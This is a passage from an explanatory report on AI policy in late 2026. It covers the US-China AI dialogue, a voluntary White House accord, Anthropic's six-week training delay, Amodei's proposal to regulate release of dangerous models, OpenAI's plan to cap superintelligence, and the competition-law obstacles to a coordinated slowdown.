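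Governments acted mainly on the question of control. After a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September a regular dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Four days later, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Neither the dialogue nor the accord limits what anyone may build, but countries would find it hard to negotiate inspections and limits without talking to each other.

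On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the delay is at least six weeks, that no incident caused it, and that smaller research projects continue. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, six weeks of progress amounts to less than two points. The delay is still notable because Anthropic chose it in advance, whereas OpenAI paused after things had gone wrong.

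Amodei also wants Congress to require restraint. According to UA.News, he proposes letting regulators ban the release of dangerous models and making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Safety work would be partly exempt, so the rule is meant to change the order of research as well as its speed. If a company uses each model to build the next, normally takes six months per generation, and can't fill the wait with other work, a 90-day wait would stretch each generation to nine months. The company would then produce four generations in three years instead of six.

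Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with a different plan. They would cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise the cap as safety methods improve. Companies would have to prove that they could manage the risks of one level before moving to the next. OpenAI added that it would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by creating it. This addresses whether superintelligence should be created at all, which the earlier pauses did not. But UA.News notes that OpenAI does not say what the government's role would be or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also admits that its suggested measure of intelligence, based on how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between companies.

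The companies may have other motives. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and slower development would save it a lot of money. Critics have long accused it of seeking rules that would hold back its competitors. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, but fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his chips. These interests suggest that outsiders should set the rules and check that companies follow them, though they don't show whether a slowdown is wise.

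Competition law also makes an agreement among companies difficult, because rivals who agree to slow down together may be forming an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Congress could settle the matter by ordering one, as Parliament did for the Staffordshire potters. But the proposals had not become law by early December, and Trump had promised in September never to "stifle" AI. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if its safety work has not made enough progress by January. Extending it while rivals keep training would be better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to hold back than the first six weeks of the delay.
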